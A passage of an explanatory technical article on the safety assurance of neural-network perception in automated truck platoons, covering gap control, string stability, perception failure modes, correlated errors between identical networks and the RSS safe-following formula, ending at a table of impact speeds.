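# Safety assurance of learned perception in vehicle platoons

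## What a platoon is and what learned perception does in it

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that drive closer together than human drivers could safely manage. A person usually drives the first vehicle, the leader. The vehicles behind it, the followers, accelerate and brake automatically, and in many recent designs they also steer automatically. Trucks are the main application, partly because a truck close behind another meets less air resistance. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Emerging technology in detail* puts the fuel saving at up to 10% for the trailing vehicles and 5% for the leader. Platooning could also save labour, since one driver could move several loads.

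A follower acts partly on the output of learned perception, which is software trained on examples to turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (laser distance measurement) into statements about the surroundings, such as "truck, 12 metres ahead" or "lane line, half a metre to the left". This software can be wrong even when the code runs as written and the hardware works. Safety assurance, the work of showing that a vehicle is safe enough for the road, originally dealt with broken parts and programming mistakes, not errors of this kind.

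### One control cycle in a two-truck platoon

In April 2025 Ease Logistics, an Ohio haulier, began running a pair of platooning tractor-trailers on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis. Kratos, a defence company, adapted the system from military use. *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* (Lockridge, 2025) describes an electronic link through which the lead driver controls the speed and direction of the second truck, which steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for portions of the trip. Professional drivers sit in both cabs and can switch the system off. Cameras and other sensors detect anything that enters the gap between the trucks, so the second truck can slow down or stop.

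Suppose the lead driver brakes gently. In a generic pair of this sort (Kratos's own software may differ), the follower's radar measures the distance to the trailer ahead and how fast that distance is changing, while camera software locates the trailer and the lane lines in the image. At about the same time, the follower receives a radio message from the leader. The vehicles send such messages, known as vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, several times a second. The gap controller then compares the measured distance with a target distance and computes an acceleration, which is negative in this case. The brakes take a moment to act on the command. *Safe Predictor-Feedback CACC with V2X-Aware Adaptive Spacing for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons*, a 2026 simulation study, assumes 110 milliseconds of processing and mechanical delay for a truck and 80 for a sedan. At 80 km/h, a truck travels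 about 2.4 metres in 110 milliseconds. The cycle repeats with each new reading.

Those 2.4 metres matter because the gaps are so short. Engineers often express a gap as a time, dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the follower's speed. The survey *Collaborative Autonomous Driving* gives typical platoon spacings of less than one second. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle (V2V) Message Content Plausibility Check for Platoons through Low-Power Beaconing* cites shorter gaps in 2013 trials by the Energy ITS project, where automated trucks drove at 80 km/h with 10 and 4.7 metres between them. Those gaps are 0.45 and 0.21 seconds, too short for a human driver to get a foot to the brake pedal.

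### Gap control with and without the radio

Many cars already have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a gap automatically using only the vehicle's own sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses speed and acceleration sent by radio from other vehicles. A simple controller shows the difference:

$a = k_1(d - d_{target}) + k_2(v_{ahead} - v) + k_3 a_{ahead}$

Here $a$ is the acceleration that the controller commands, $d$ is the measured gap, $v$ is the follower's speed, and $v_{ahead}$ and $a_{ahead}$ are the speed and acceleration of the vehicle in front. The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ set how strongly the follower reacts to each term. ACC has the first two terms, because a radar supplies the gap and the speed difference. CACC adds the third term.

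In principle, an ACC system could work out the third term from its own radar, but only after a delay. The radar gives separate distance readings, and the software needs several of them, plus some smoothing, to estimate acceleration. By then the truck in front has been slowing for a while. A radio message can deliver the same number almost at once, and most of the benefit of CACC comes from avoiding that delay.

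The designer also chooses $d_{target}$. Under a constant distance policy, it is the same number of metres at any speed. Under a constant time gap policy, it grows with speed as $d_{target} = d_0 + hv$, where $h$ is the chosen time gap and $d_0$ is the small gap left at standstill. With $h$ at half a second and $d_0$ at 2 metres, the target is about 13 metres at 80 km/h and under 8 metres at 40 km/h. A constant distance policy keeps trucks closer together at motorway speed, where drag matters most, but the platoon is harder to keep stable.

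A platoon is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from vehicle to vehicle down the line. If the leader of a five-truck platoon slows by 2 km/h and each follower slows by 50% more than the truck ahead, the second truck slows by 3 km/h and the fifth by about 10 km/h. In a longer line, or after harder initial braking, a follower would use up its gap and hit the truck ahead. ACC is never string stable when it keeps a constant distance, but it may be when it keeps a constant time gap long enough to absorb the delays in sensing and braking. CACC reduces the delay, so it permits a shorter gap under either policy.

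None of this lets the controller check whether $d$ is right. If perception estimates the gap at 20 metres when it is 12, the formula gives the correct output for a 20-metre gap, and the follower closes in on the vehicle ahead.

### What only the follower's own sensors can supply

*Vehicular Platoon Communication*, another survey, lists location, speed and acceleration among the data that platooning vehicles exchange by radio. Speed and acceleration come from the leader's own instruments, which can measure them much better than a radar on the truck behind.

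Followers need onboard sensors to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, because ordinary satellite positions can be metres off, which is a lot when the gap is ten metres, and sometimes there is no signal at all. *A Novel Path Planning Algorithm for Truck Platooning Using V2V Communication* describes a design in which the followers' driving algorithm does not use GPS, because reception fails in places like tunnels. The followers use radar and cameras to find the vehicles and lanes ahead. *Platooning with Ease on the I-70* (Arminas, 2025) reports that the Ease project team first drove its Interstate 70 routes without automation, partly to find the GPS dead zones.

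A follower also needs its own perception to stay in its lane. A leader can transmit its path for the follower to trace, but if the leader drifts over the line, a follower that only traces will drift too. The follower needs a camera to find its own position relative to the lane markings, and the trailer in front blocks much of the view. The follower has less need to read road signs while a human leader reads them and slows down accordingly, but it needs to read them itself as soon as it loses the link or leaves the platoon.

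In a cut-in, a car from outside the platoon pulls into the gap between two trucks, and it usually sends the platoon no data. The follower still receives messages reporting that the leader is cruising at a steady 80 km/h, while the car directly in front of it may be braking. Those messages are accurate but misleading, so the follower depends on its own sensors to detect that the vehicle ahead has changed.

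Only some of this sensing is learned. A radar calculates range from an echo's travel time, using signal-processing code that engineers wrote and can check line by line. Learning is usually used for identification, such as telling whether an echo came from a car or an overhead sign, which streaks on the asphalt are lane lines, and what a traffic sign shows. Developers now mostly use neural networks for these tasks.

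### How a perception network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, often many millions of them. To train one to detect vehicles, developers collect road images and have people mark the vehicles in each. The training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the human marking, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. Developers then test the network on marked images that they kept out of training. The network's ability to recognize the back of a trailer is spread across the weights, and nobody writes a rule for what one looks like, so a reviewer who reads the program code will learn almost nothing about which trailers the network would miss.

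What the network learns depends on the training distribution, meaning the mix of roads, vehicles, weather and light in the data. Good test scores are evidence of how it handles inputs from the same mix, but they are very weak evidence of how it handles out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The network will still produce an answer for those inputs. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, point out that no dataset can represent every real-world configuration and generalisation to unfamiliar surroundings remains imperfect. They give examples that are ordinary for a truck: construction zones, worn lane markings, debris falling from other vehicles, and snow that hides the lane edges and scatters the lidar returns.

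Developers address this partly by restricting where the vehicle may drive. The operating conditions (the industry's term is "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer claims the system is safe. Lu and colleagues note that most automated trucks today keep to well-defined highway corridors with fairly predictable traffic.

The claim takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies commonly use the term. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak, a developer of single driverless trucks, considered its safety case for long-haul driving 93% complete. The figure presumably measures progress through the company's own list of things to show, and is not a probability.

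Operating conditions restrict the inputs but cannot guarantee that each one resembles the training data. A permitted road in permitted weather can still hold a trailer unlike any in that data. This is why there is interest in runtime monitors, which check another component during operation and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. For a perception network, a monitor might check whether the current images resemble the training images, or whether the camera and the radar agree. An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can then switch to a safer way of driving. A follower in a platoon has an option that a single truck lacks, because it can open the gap and continue with less cooperation.

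### Platooning in late 2026

Earlier attempts to commercialize platooning achieved little. Peloton Technology, a Californian start-up that had promised truck fleets a platooning product for 2017, ceased operations in 2021. Most current systems are human-led, and deployments in the United States are still small.

In the best-known recent run, in June 2026, Kratos sent a human-driven tractor-trailer and an automated follower across the country with equipment for a NASCAR race in San Diego. Trucking Dive reported a route from Florida to North Carolina to San Diego and back, expected to cover about 6,000 miles between June 12 and June 26. A safety rider sat in the follower throughout. Kratos (2026) presents the trip as proof that the technology is mature, but its announcement does not report how often the rider had to intervene, which would be the most relevant measure.

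Bremer and Failla's *Driving Change* (2025), presented to an Ohio freight conference, reports that the Interstate 70 project's trucks had covered over 2,700 miles in platoon formation, in close to 50 hours. Fuel economy was 8.88 miles per gallon with platooning and 7.86 without. That is about 11% less fuel, more than WIPO's upper figure for a trailing truck, so some of the saving probably reflects other differences between the trips. The 2,700 miles, with a professional driver ready to take over, provide almost no evidence about rare perception errors. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reports that the corridor has since gained a second deployment, three automated trucks for the carrier Nussbaum.

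Chinese companies report far larger numbers. KargoBot, a spin-off of the ride-hailing company Didi, runs convoys in which one human-driven truck leads two to six automated ones. China Daily's *Experts eye future of autonomous trunking logistics* (2025) put its convoy driving at over 20 million kilometres in May 2025, and The Driven's *Electric trucks in China have already ditched diesel* (2026) put its total automated driving at over 35 million kilometres by April 2026. The human leader handles difficult parts of the route, such as toll booths and construction sites. China Daily reports that a rival, Pony.ai, which had around 200 trucks in November 2025, has permission to test driverless followers behind a human-driven leader on the expressway between Beijing and Tianjin. Pony.ai's newest trucks can drive singly or in platoons, and in *Scaling Autonomous Freight* the company expects to have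 500 to 1,000 of them on the road within two to three years. Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles* notes that China does not yet have unrestricted nationwide operation.

Companies are also starting to deploy single driverless trucks, which have no leader to follow. Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Volvo uses Aurora's system in about 20 trucks, which still carry safety drivers, and plans to remove the drivers in the first quarter of 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*. Kodiak intends to remove its safety observer by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Ease now has two electric trucks without cabs hauling freight between its sites in Marysville, Ohio,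 according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026).

Lu and colleagues argue that platoons with a human leader are a sensible intermediate step towards trucks that drive themselves. A professional driver in front handles the rare and ambiguous situations, V2V and the leader's guidance simplify what the follower has to perceive, and the same follower can later drive alone. In support, they cite 53 major North American truck crashes from 2021 to 2026, 58.5% of which they attribute mainly to the truck driver. That is a good argument for automation but a poor one for keeping a truck driver in the lead, and a list of crashes cannot show how often a driver's judgement prevented one. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) gives more weight to the leader's fallibility and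 proposes that followers adjust their following distance according to how reliable the particular human leader is.

The claim that platooning simplifies perception is largely right for speed and route, but not for a car that cuts in behind the leader, because the lead driver can do little to help. It is also unclear whether platooning prepares a network for driving alone, because so much of what its cameras record is the back of one trailer.

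Public accounts rarely disclose how much of the perception in these trucks is learned. Kratos mentions "GPS, onboard sensors, and advanced vehicle controls". Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an earlier pair of Ease trucks in Ohio had radar, a V2V link from Bosch and "artificial intelligence", but did not explain what the artificial intelligence did. Einride, which makes the cabless trucks, has disclosed more. IO+'s *DAF and Einride accelerate development of autonomous e-trucks* (2026) describes a deep-learning network for normal driving alongside a rule-based safety layer that regulators can audit. It is reasonable to guess that the object detection on the Interstate 70 trucks also uses a neural network. Kratos would have to say whether the follower would still brake for a car cutting in if that network missed it.

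## How learned perception fails in a platoon

If a follower's network misses a car that has cut in, the gap controller keeps regulating the distance to the truck beyond it. The controller can also receive a detection of a vehicle that is not there, a wrong range, speed or class, or a correct answer that arrives too late. Sorting failures by what reaches the controller is useful because one bad input can have many causes, and because the sorting shows which failures the radio would expose.

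### What reaches the controller

Radio messages are good evidence about other members of the platoon but almost no evidence about anything else. If a follower's network stops detecting the leader, messages still arrive from a truck that should be directly ahead. But if a motorcycle pulls in between the two trucks and the network does not detect it, no message contradicts the apparently empty gap. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021), a study for the US road-safety regulator, traced the possible causes of this kind of crash. The following trucks in that study still had drivers who could brake, which driverless trucks would not have.

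The opposite error is detecting a phantom vehicle. The network might mistake a shadow in the gap for a car, causing the follower to brake hard in front of the truck behind it. The follower cannot safely dismiss the detection even if the leader reports a steady 80 km/h, because it would receive the same message after a real cut-in.

A wrong speed estimate is fairly easy to detect, because the follower can compare it with the speed the leader transmits by radio. A wrong range estimate is harder to detect, because the two trucks' speeds only determine how the gap changes, not how long it is. If the estimated gap jumps from 12 to 20 metres in a tenth of a second while both trucks report 80 km/h, something is wrong. But the speeds can't reveal an estimate that has been 8 metres too long since the platoon formed, because it changes just as the true gap does. The categories of error also overlap.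 *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a large position error can count as both a missed object and a phantom.

The effect of a misclassification depends on how the software uses the label. For example, a follower that reads an 80 sign as 30 may slow sharply. While the link to the leader works, the leader's steady speed gives the follower a reason to doubt the reading. If the link fails, the follower loses this check just as it has to rely on signs.

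Learned perception can also fail by responding too late. If two trucks brake equally hard from 80 km/h and the follower starts 0.3 seconds after the leader, it stops 6.7 metres closer to the leader than it began, which is most of a 10-metre gap. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio is a strong remedy when the follower is slow to detect the leader's braking, but it doesn't help a follower that is slow to recognize a deer. ENSEMBLE, a European project on platoons of mixed truck brands, added V2V to adaptive cruise control partly to give followers earlier notice of emergency braking.

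### Errors without a fault

All of these errors can occur when nothing is broken. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctions. Under this standard, a dead camera pixel and a programming mistake that attaches the wrong time to an image are both faults. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022), in which either the specification left something out or a component works as built but does not perform well enough.

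Engineers can distinguish a computer or program fault from an error in the trained weights by replaying a recording. They take a clean image in which the network missed a motorcycle and run the same network on it, using a new computer and code known to be correct. If the network now detects the motorcycle, the original computer or program was at fault. If it still misses the motorcycle, the error lies in the trained weights, and there is no part to replace or faulty line of code to correct.

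Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the problems of cameras, lidar and radar into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They place hardware, calibration and software problems under ISO 26262, and fog or glare under ISO 21448. They cover only faults in the sensor data that go into the network, not cases where the network misses a motorcycle in a good image. Combinations deserve attention because a scratched lens that causes little trouble by day may smear headlights at night into patterns absent from the training data.

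Platoon projects have used both standards. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, ENSEMBLE analysed electronic malfunctions and functional insufficiencies separately, and put its basic platooning function into seven demonstrator trucks. Polinori and colleagues also analysed the two separately, for two designs on paper, one with two trucks and one with three. They judged the collision mitigation system, which brakes automatically for obstacles, to be the most safety-critical part of the design. This is expert judgement about concepts, with no count of failures on the road.

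Errors in learned perception are also harder to notice. A broken camera often produces a blank or frozen image, whereas a network's wrong output usually looks like a correct one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that a network can give a wrong output with high confidence, so its confidence score alone is not enough to detect the failure. A later section covers monitors that try to detect these failures more reliably.

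### What the truck ahead hides

Close following makes perception harder because the vehicle ahead blocks more of the follower's view. Suppose a camera on the follower's centre line is 10 metres behind a trailer 2.6 metres wide. At 50 metres from the camera, the trailer blocks a strip of the scene 13 metres wide, or about three and a half American motorway lanes. If the camera were 50 metres behind the trailer, the blocked strip at that distance would be 2.6 metres wide.

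The trailer ahead also hides the lane lines. On a straight road with lanes 3.7 metres wide, it blocks the follower's view of each line beyond about 14 metres. At 80 km/h the follower covers that distance in 0.64 seconds, so its camera gives very little warning of upcoming curves. A sign 5 metres to the side of the truck's centre line comes into view at about 38 metres, or 1.7 seconds before the follower passes it. Sensors mounted at the edges of the cab would have a somewhat better view.

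Obstacles are the more serious problem. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (Li, Darbha and Zhou, 2026) describes a leader that detects an object on the road and steers around it. The second vehicle cannot detect the object until the leader has moved out of the way, and by then it may be too late to plan its own safe path. Vehicles further back may detect the object even later. Followers could instead copy the leader's path, but a follow-up paper from November, *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (Li, Darbha and Zhou, 2026), shows that steering errors can accumulate when each vehicle traces the one in front. Both papers rely on theory and simulation, without measurements from trucks.

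Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann argue in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* that followers often cannot change lanes to avoid a hazard because the lead vehicle obstructs their view of the road. They therefore concentrate on emergency braking, which the leader or a roadside unit can order by radio. This works for a hazard that the leader notices, but not for a tyre tread that comes off the leader's own trailer.

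Direct data on blocked views are scarce. *TruckV2X* (2025), a dataset built around trucks, counts the objects within 120 metres that a vehicle's sensors cannot detect because something blocks the view. The average for the truck is 20 to 30 objects, most of them hidden by buildings and other fixed structures, since the truck's sensors sit high up. The dataset also counts what a truck hides from a nearby car and what a trailer hides from its own tractor, but neither situation matches that of a follower 10 metres behind a trailer.

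The trailer also changes what the image looks like. Drivers rarely follow a truck at 10 metres at motorway speed, so ordinary driving data probably contain few images in which cargo doors fill the centre of the frame. Such images may lack the cues a network normally uses to judge distance, such as the horizon and the stretch of road between the vehicles. It would be easy to test how much this matters by running the same detector at gaps of 50, 20 and 10 metres on the same road and comparing the error rates.

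### Darkness, weather and unfamiliar scenes

Other causes of failure affect any automated vehicle, though some are worse in a platoon. In darkness a camera collects less light, so random sensor noise makes up more of the image. Low sun and oncoming headlights can wash out part of it. Rain, snow and fog scatter lidar pulses. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but its signal can bounce off a surface on the way to or from an object and produce a ghost target where there is nothing. Possenti and colleagues also list water and dust on the radar's cover as known problems. A truck close behind another on a wet road drives through the leading truck's spray for hours, so its sensors may be exposed to worse conditions than those forecast.

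Developers can imitate many of these conditions. Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 routines that corrupt recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity, and showed what the corrupted data look like using recordings from a single vehicle. Measuring how often a given detector fails on such data would take further work, and repeating the measurements with the views that following vehicles have would take more.

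Distribution shift, in which the inputs on the road differ from the training distribution, is a broader cause, and it can happen even if each input looks ordinary to a person. A carrier may buy trailers in a new colour, extend its route into a region with different lane markings, or fit cameras with a different lens. Even a better camera could make the network perform worse, because the same trailer at the same distance now covers a different number of pixels. An attacker can also manipulate the inputs to cause an error.

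### A follower with one fisheye camera

In *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a car they built that follows another using a single camera and needs no radar, radio or lane lines. Blocked lane markings were part of their motivation. The camera's 216-degree field of view keeps the car ahead in the image even in a tight turn.

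The network takes the current image and several earlier ones. It estimates how far away things are in each image and which parts show the car ahead. It places those parts on an overhead map for each image, combines the maps, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate a better-equipped system that had centimetre-accurate satellite positioning on both cars. They kept 4,000 of their 30,000 frames for testing.

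On a 1.5 km route with curves, junctions and roundabouts, the car's following distance was off target by 0.22 metres on average and 0.94 metres at most. These figures include both perception and control errors. A conventional system that used radar and received the lead car's wheel speed by radio did about equally well, with an average error of 0.24 metres and a maximum of 0.89 metres.

The worst results came when the lead car changed speed suddenly. When it accelerated from standstill to 20 km/h, the follower fell up to 4.23 metres behind its target. Falling behind is safer than getting too close, although it leaves room for another vehicle to cut into the platoon. Hard braking is more dangerous. When the lead car braked from 5 m/s, the error reached 2.00 metres and the follower stopped 3.0 metres behind it. The response time was 87 milliseconds, in which a truck at 80 km/h would travel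 about 2 metres.

Zhang and colleagues describe one way training can go wrong, known in the literature as causal confusion. Roadside objects shift on the map between images by the distance the follower has moved, so a network can work out the follower's speed from them. In most training frames, continuing at that speed is nearly the right answer, so the network can score well while largely ignoring the car ahead. It would then do well on recorded data but fail on the road as soon as the lead car braked.

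The paper's solution is to mask out everything except the car ahead before the network plans a path. This seems to have worked, but it has a drawback that would matter in a platoon. A planner that receives no information about pedestrians, debris or a motorcycle in the next lane can avoid them only by copying a lead car that does. The paper reports successful runs through dense bicycle and scooter traffic, where the human driver in front presumably did most of the avoiding.

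Zhang and colleagues tested only one follower, and on the 1.5 km route the lead car stayed below 6 m/s, about a quarter of a truck's motorway speed. They leave longer platoons to future work. *A Scaled Three-Vehicle Platooning Platform* (2026) had two followers but avoided the problem of recognizing vehicles by fixing a printed 10 cm marker to the back of each vehicle being followed. Its small vehicles changed lanes in an indoor corridor at 0.2 m/s. This setup is reasonable for studying steering, but it provides no evidence about learned perception.

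### Measuring the gap from a number plate

A single camera has a basic difficulty with distance, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, get around this with American number plates, whose characters have a known height. The distance is

$D = fH/h$

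where $H$ is the true height of the characters, $h$ is their height in the image in pixels, and $f$ is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With parked vehicles 10 metres apart, the mean error was 2.3%.

To use the formula, the software must identify which state issued the plate, because $H$ is 72 mm in Michigan and 63 mm in Texas. If it mistakes a Texas plate for a Michigan one, it will report a 10-metre gap as 11.4 metres. Reddy and Liu's software identified the state correctly 94.7% of the time.

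When something hides the plate, the system falls back on MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth across a whole image. MiDaS outputs only relative depth, such as one object being twice as far away as another. While the plate is visible, the system uses it to calculate the factor that converts these values into metres. When the plate is hidden, the system keeps using the last factor, which gradually goes out of date.

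Reddy and Liu tested this on a 60-second drive in which the plate was hidden for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds at a time. MiDaS alone had a mean error of 6.1% at 10 metres, and the combination had 2.8%. They expect the combination's error to drift towards 6.1% once the plate has been hidden for about half a second, and they consider its collision timing less reliable after about 2 seconds. Mud or snow can hide a trailer's plate all day, much longer than the interruptions in the test.

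An error of 6.1% is 0.6 metres on a 10-metre gap. A platoon could probably absorb a constant error of that size, but 6.1% is an average, and the controller also reacts to changes in the error. Two other depth networks, ZoeDepth and Depth Anything, did much worse in a preliminary comparison on a suburban Michigan road, with errors of 14.2% and 18.7%. Reddy and Liu had not tuned either network to their camera, and they attribute the larger errors to distribution shift, including the difference in camera. Some tuning would surely help, so these results are better evidence of how such networks perform untuned than of how well they can perform.

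The system is also slow. With MiDaS running, the live display managed about one frame per second on a laptop, and a truck at 80 km/h travels 22 metres between such frames. The test drive was recorded at 30 frames per second, so the software presumably processed it afterwards. A cut-in adds further delay. When the measured distance jumps, the software treats the vehicle ahead as new, sets the relative speed to zero and withholds collision warnings for 0.4 seconds. This rule produced no false warnings during two changes of lead vehicle on the test drive, and it is sensible at ordinary distances. In the Energy ITS trials, however, the trucks drove 10 metres apart, a gap of 0.45 seconds, so the warnings would be withheld for nearly the whole gap.

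All of this evidence comes from one camera behind one vehicle or plate, and much of it was recorded at a standstill. The study included no platoon driving.

### The same network in every truck

In December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed this way. The error was in prediction and may not have involved detection, and the cars were driving separately. But the crashes show how a second vehicle with the same software can repeat the first one's error, and in a platoon the second truck would arrive about half a second later.

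If all followers run the same network, their errors will be correlated. When one follower is wrong, the next is more likely than usual to be wrong too. This is because the network produces the same output for the same input, and the followers get similar inputs as they pass the same worn lane markings in the same light. Their images still differ slightly, since each follower has a different vehicle in front and passes a given spot at a slightly different moment.

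This undermines redundancy, the practice of having several components do one job so that a single failure does no harm. Suppose each of two networks is wrong with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong at once is

$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$

If $p$ is one in a thousand and the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), both networks fail on one input in a million. With $\rho = 0.6$, both fail on about 600 inputs in a million. With $\rho = 1$, the second network fails whenever the first does, so it adds nothing.

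The 0.6 comes from Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They trained pairs of image classifiers with separate training data, different designs and different starting weights, and even the most diverse pairs had an error correlation close to 0.60. They could train the correlation down to zero, but this made the individual networks worse. The networks classified handwritten characters and small pictures of everyday objects, and they made far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a road vehicle, so 0.6 is not an estimate for trucks. It does show that a developer has to measure independence rather than assume it.

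In a small experiment with 2,000 training images and 500 test images, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*) also found that networks of similar design had strongly correlated errors, while quite different methods had weaker correlations. They name connected self-driving cars as an area of concern, because different suppliers may train on similar data. Buying the second truck's perception from another company may therefore give less protection against shared errors than expected.

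Agreement among followers in a platoon is therefore weak evidence. If three trucks with the same network all report an empty road, that is closer to one observation than to three. A different kind of sensor is a better check. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors by giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation more than their other methods did, though not enough to match independent networks. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit do, but spray from the truck ahead can degrade the camera on every follower at once, leaving each with only its radar.

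Uniform software does have one practical advantage, since a single correction repairs every vehicle. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024. A carrier with a different network in each truck would have to find, correct and retest the error several times.

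## How a perception error becomes a collision

A wrong output from a follower's network does no harm while the follower has room to stop. The room it needs depends on its speed, its brakes and those of the vehicle ahead, and how long the error delays its braking.

### The distance a follower needs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the car-technology company Mobileye, combines these quantities in one formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how far a vehicle must stay behind another to be able to stop in time, even if the one ahead brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect:

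$d_{safe} = \left[\, v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}\rho^2 + \dfrac{(v + a_{max}\rho)^2}{2b} - \dfrac{v_{ahead}^2}{2b_{ahead}} \,\right]_+$

The response time $\rho$ runs from the moment the vehicle ahead starts braking until the follower does. During that time the follower covers $v\rho$ at its current speed $v$, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}\rho^2$ if it is accelerating at the highest rate allowed, $a_{max}$. The fraction with $b$ is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, where $b$ is the weakest braking it is sure to achieve. The formula subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead travels before it stops, based on its speed $v_{ahead}$ and the hardest braking to expect from it, $b_{ahead}$. The plus sign after the bracket turns a negative result into zero.

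Suppose two trucks drive at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the follower does not accelerate during the response time, and both brake at 6 m/s². Their braking distances cancel, so the required gap is $v\rho$. This is 6.7 metres for a response time of 0.3 seconds and 22.2 metres for 1.0 second. Each extra 0.1 seconds adds 2.2 metres. If the follower can only brake at 5 m/s², the gap must be 8.2 metres longer.

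A late detection lengthens $\rho$. A wrong range makes the follower compare the wrong gap with $d_{safe}$, which is itself unchanged. The error can also make the acceleration term matter, since a follower that mistakes a 12-metre gap for 20 metres may be speeding up when the truck ahead brakes. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for a response time of 1.0 second adds 4.3 metres to the distance needed.

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies the formula to a platoon of two trucks. The lead driver's reaction time does not count, because the gap stays the same until the leader brakes. Changes in road surface and load during a trip affect braking, and rain can lengthen $\rho$ by weakening the radio link. The paper treats any gap below $d_{safe}$ as a hazard of the most serious class in ISO 26262.

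The braking values are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. A follower cannot know exactly how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. If it allows for unlimited braking, it must treat that vehicle as stationary, which at 80 km/h requires a gap of about 48 metres even with a response time of 0.3 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the agreed value, the guarantee no longer holds.

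The mathematics seems sound, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rule for vehicles travelling in the same direction. But a follower can only obey the rule if it knows the gap to the vehicle ahead. To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object. The correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt that independence if both subsystems are neural networks.

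### One second without the truck ahead

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates one vehicle following another on a motorway. When the lead vehicle disappeared from the follower's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the lead vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the vehicles came within a metre of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally. At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 13.3 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is more than the gap between vehicles in many platoons.

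Suppose the two trucks from the example are 10 metres apart and the follower starts braking 1.0 second after the leader. In that second the leader slows from 22.2 to 16.2 m/s while the follower holds its speed, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres and the closing speed reaches 6 m/s. Both trucks then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays constant and the remaining 7 metres last another 1.2 seconds. The trucks collide about 2.2 seconds after the leader started braking, at a closing speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h).

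To avoid contact, the follower would have had to brake at 8.6 m/s² from the moment it reacted, which is probably more than a loaded truck can manage. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates perception errors by the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision. This is a sensible way to separate serious errors from trivial ones, but it depends on the closing speed. The required deceleration is zero for two trucks both driving at 80 km/h, even if the gap is 10 metres and the follower no longer detects the leader at all. The paper also uses a more cautious test based on the positions each vehicle could reach by braking or accelerating. In one recording, that test still indicated danger after both vehicles had stopped.

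### Do short gaps make collisions milder?

Researchers on automated highways in the 1990s argued for driving vehicles very close together because, if something went wrong, they would collide before much of a speed difference could develop, so the damage should be minor. The table gives the impact speeds needed to check this argument in the example. The leader brakes from 80 km/h to a stop at 6 m/s², and the follower either brakes at the same rate after 1.0 second or never brakes.

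| Gap | Follower brakes after 1.0 s | Follower never brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 6.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 6.0 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
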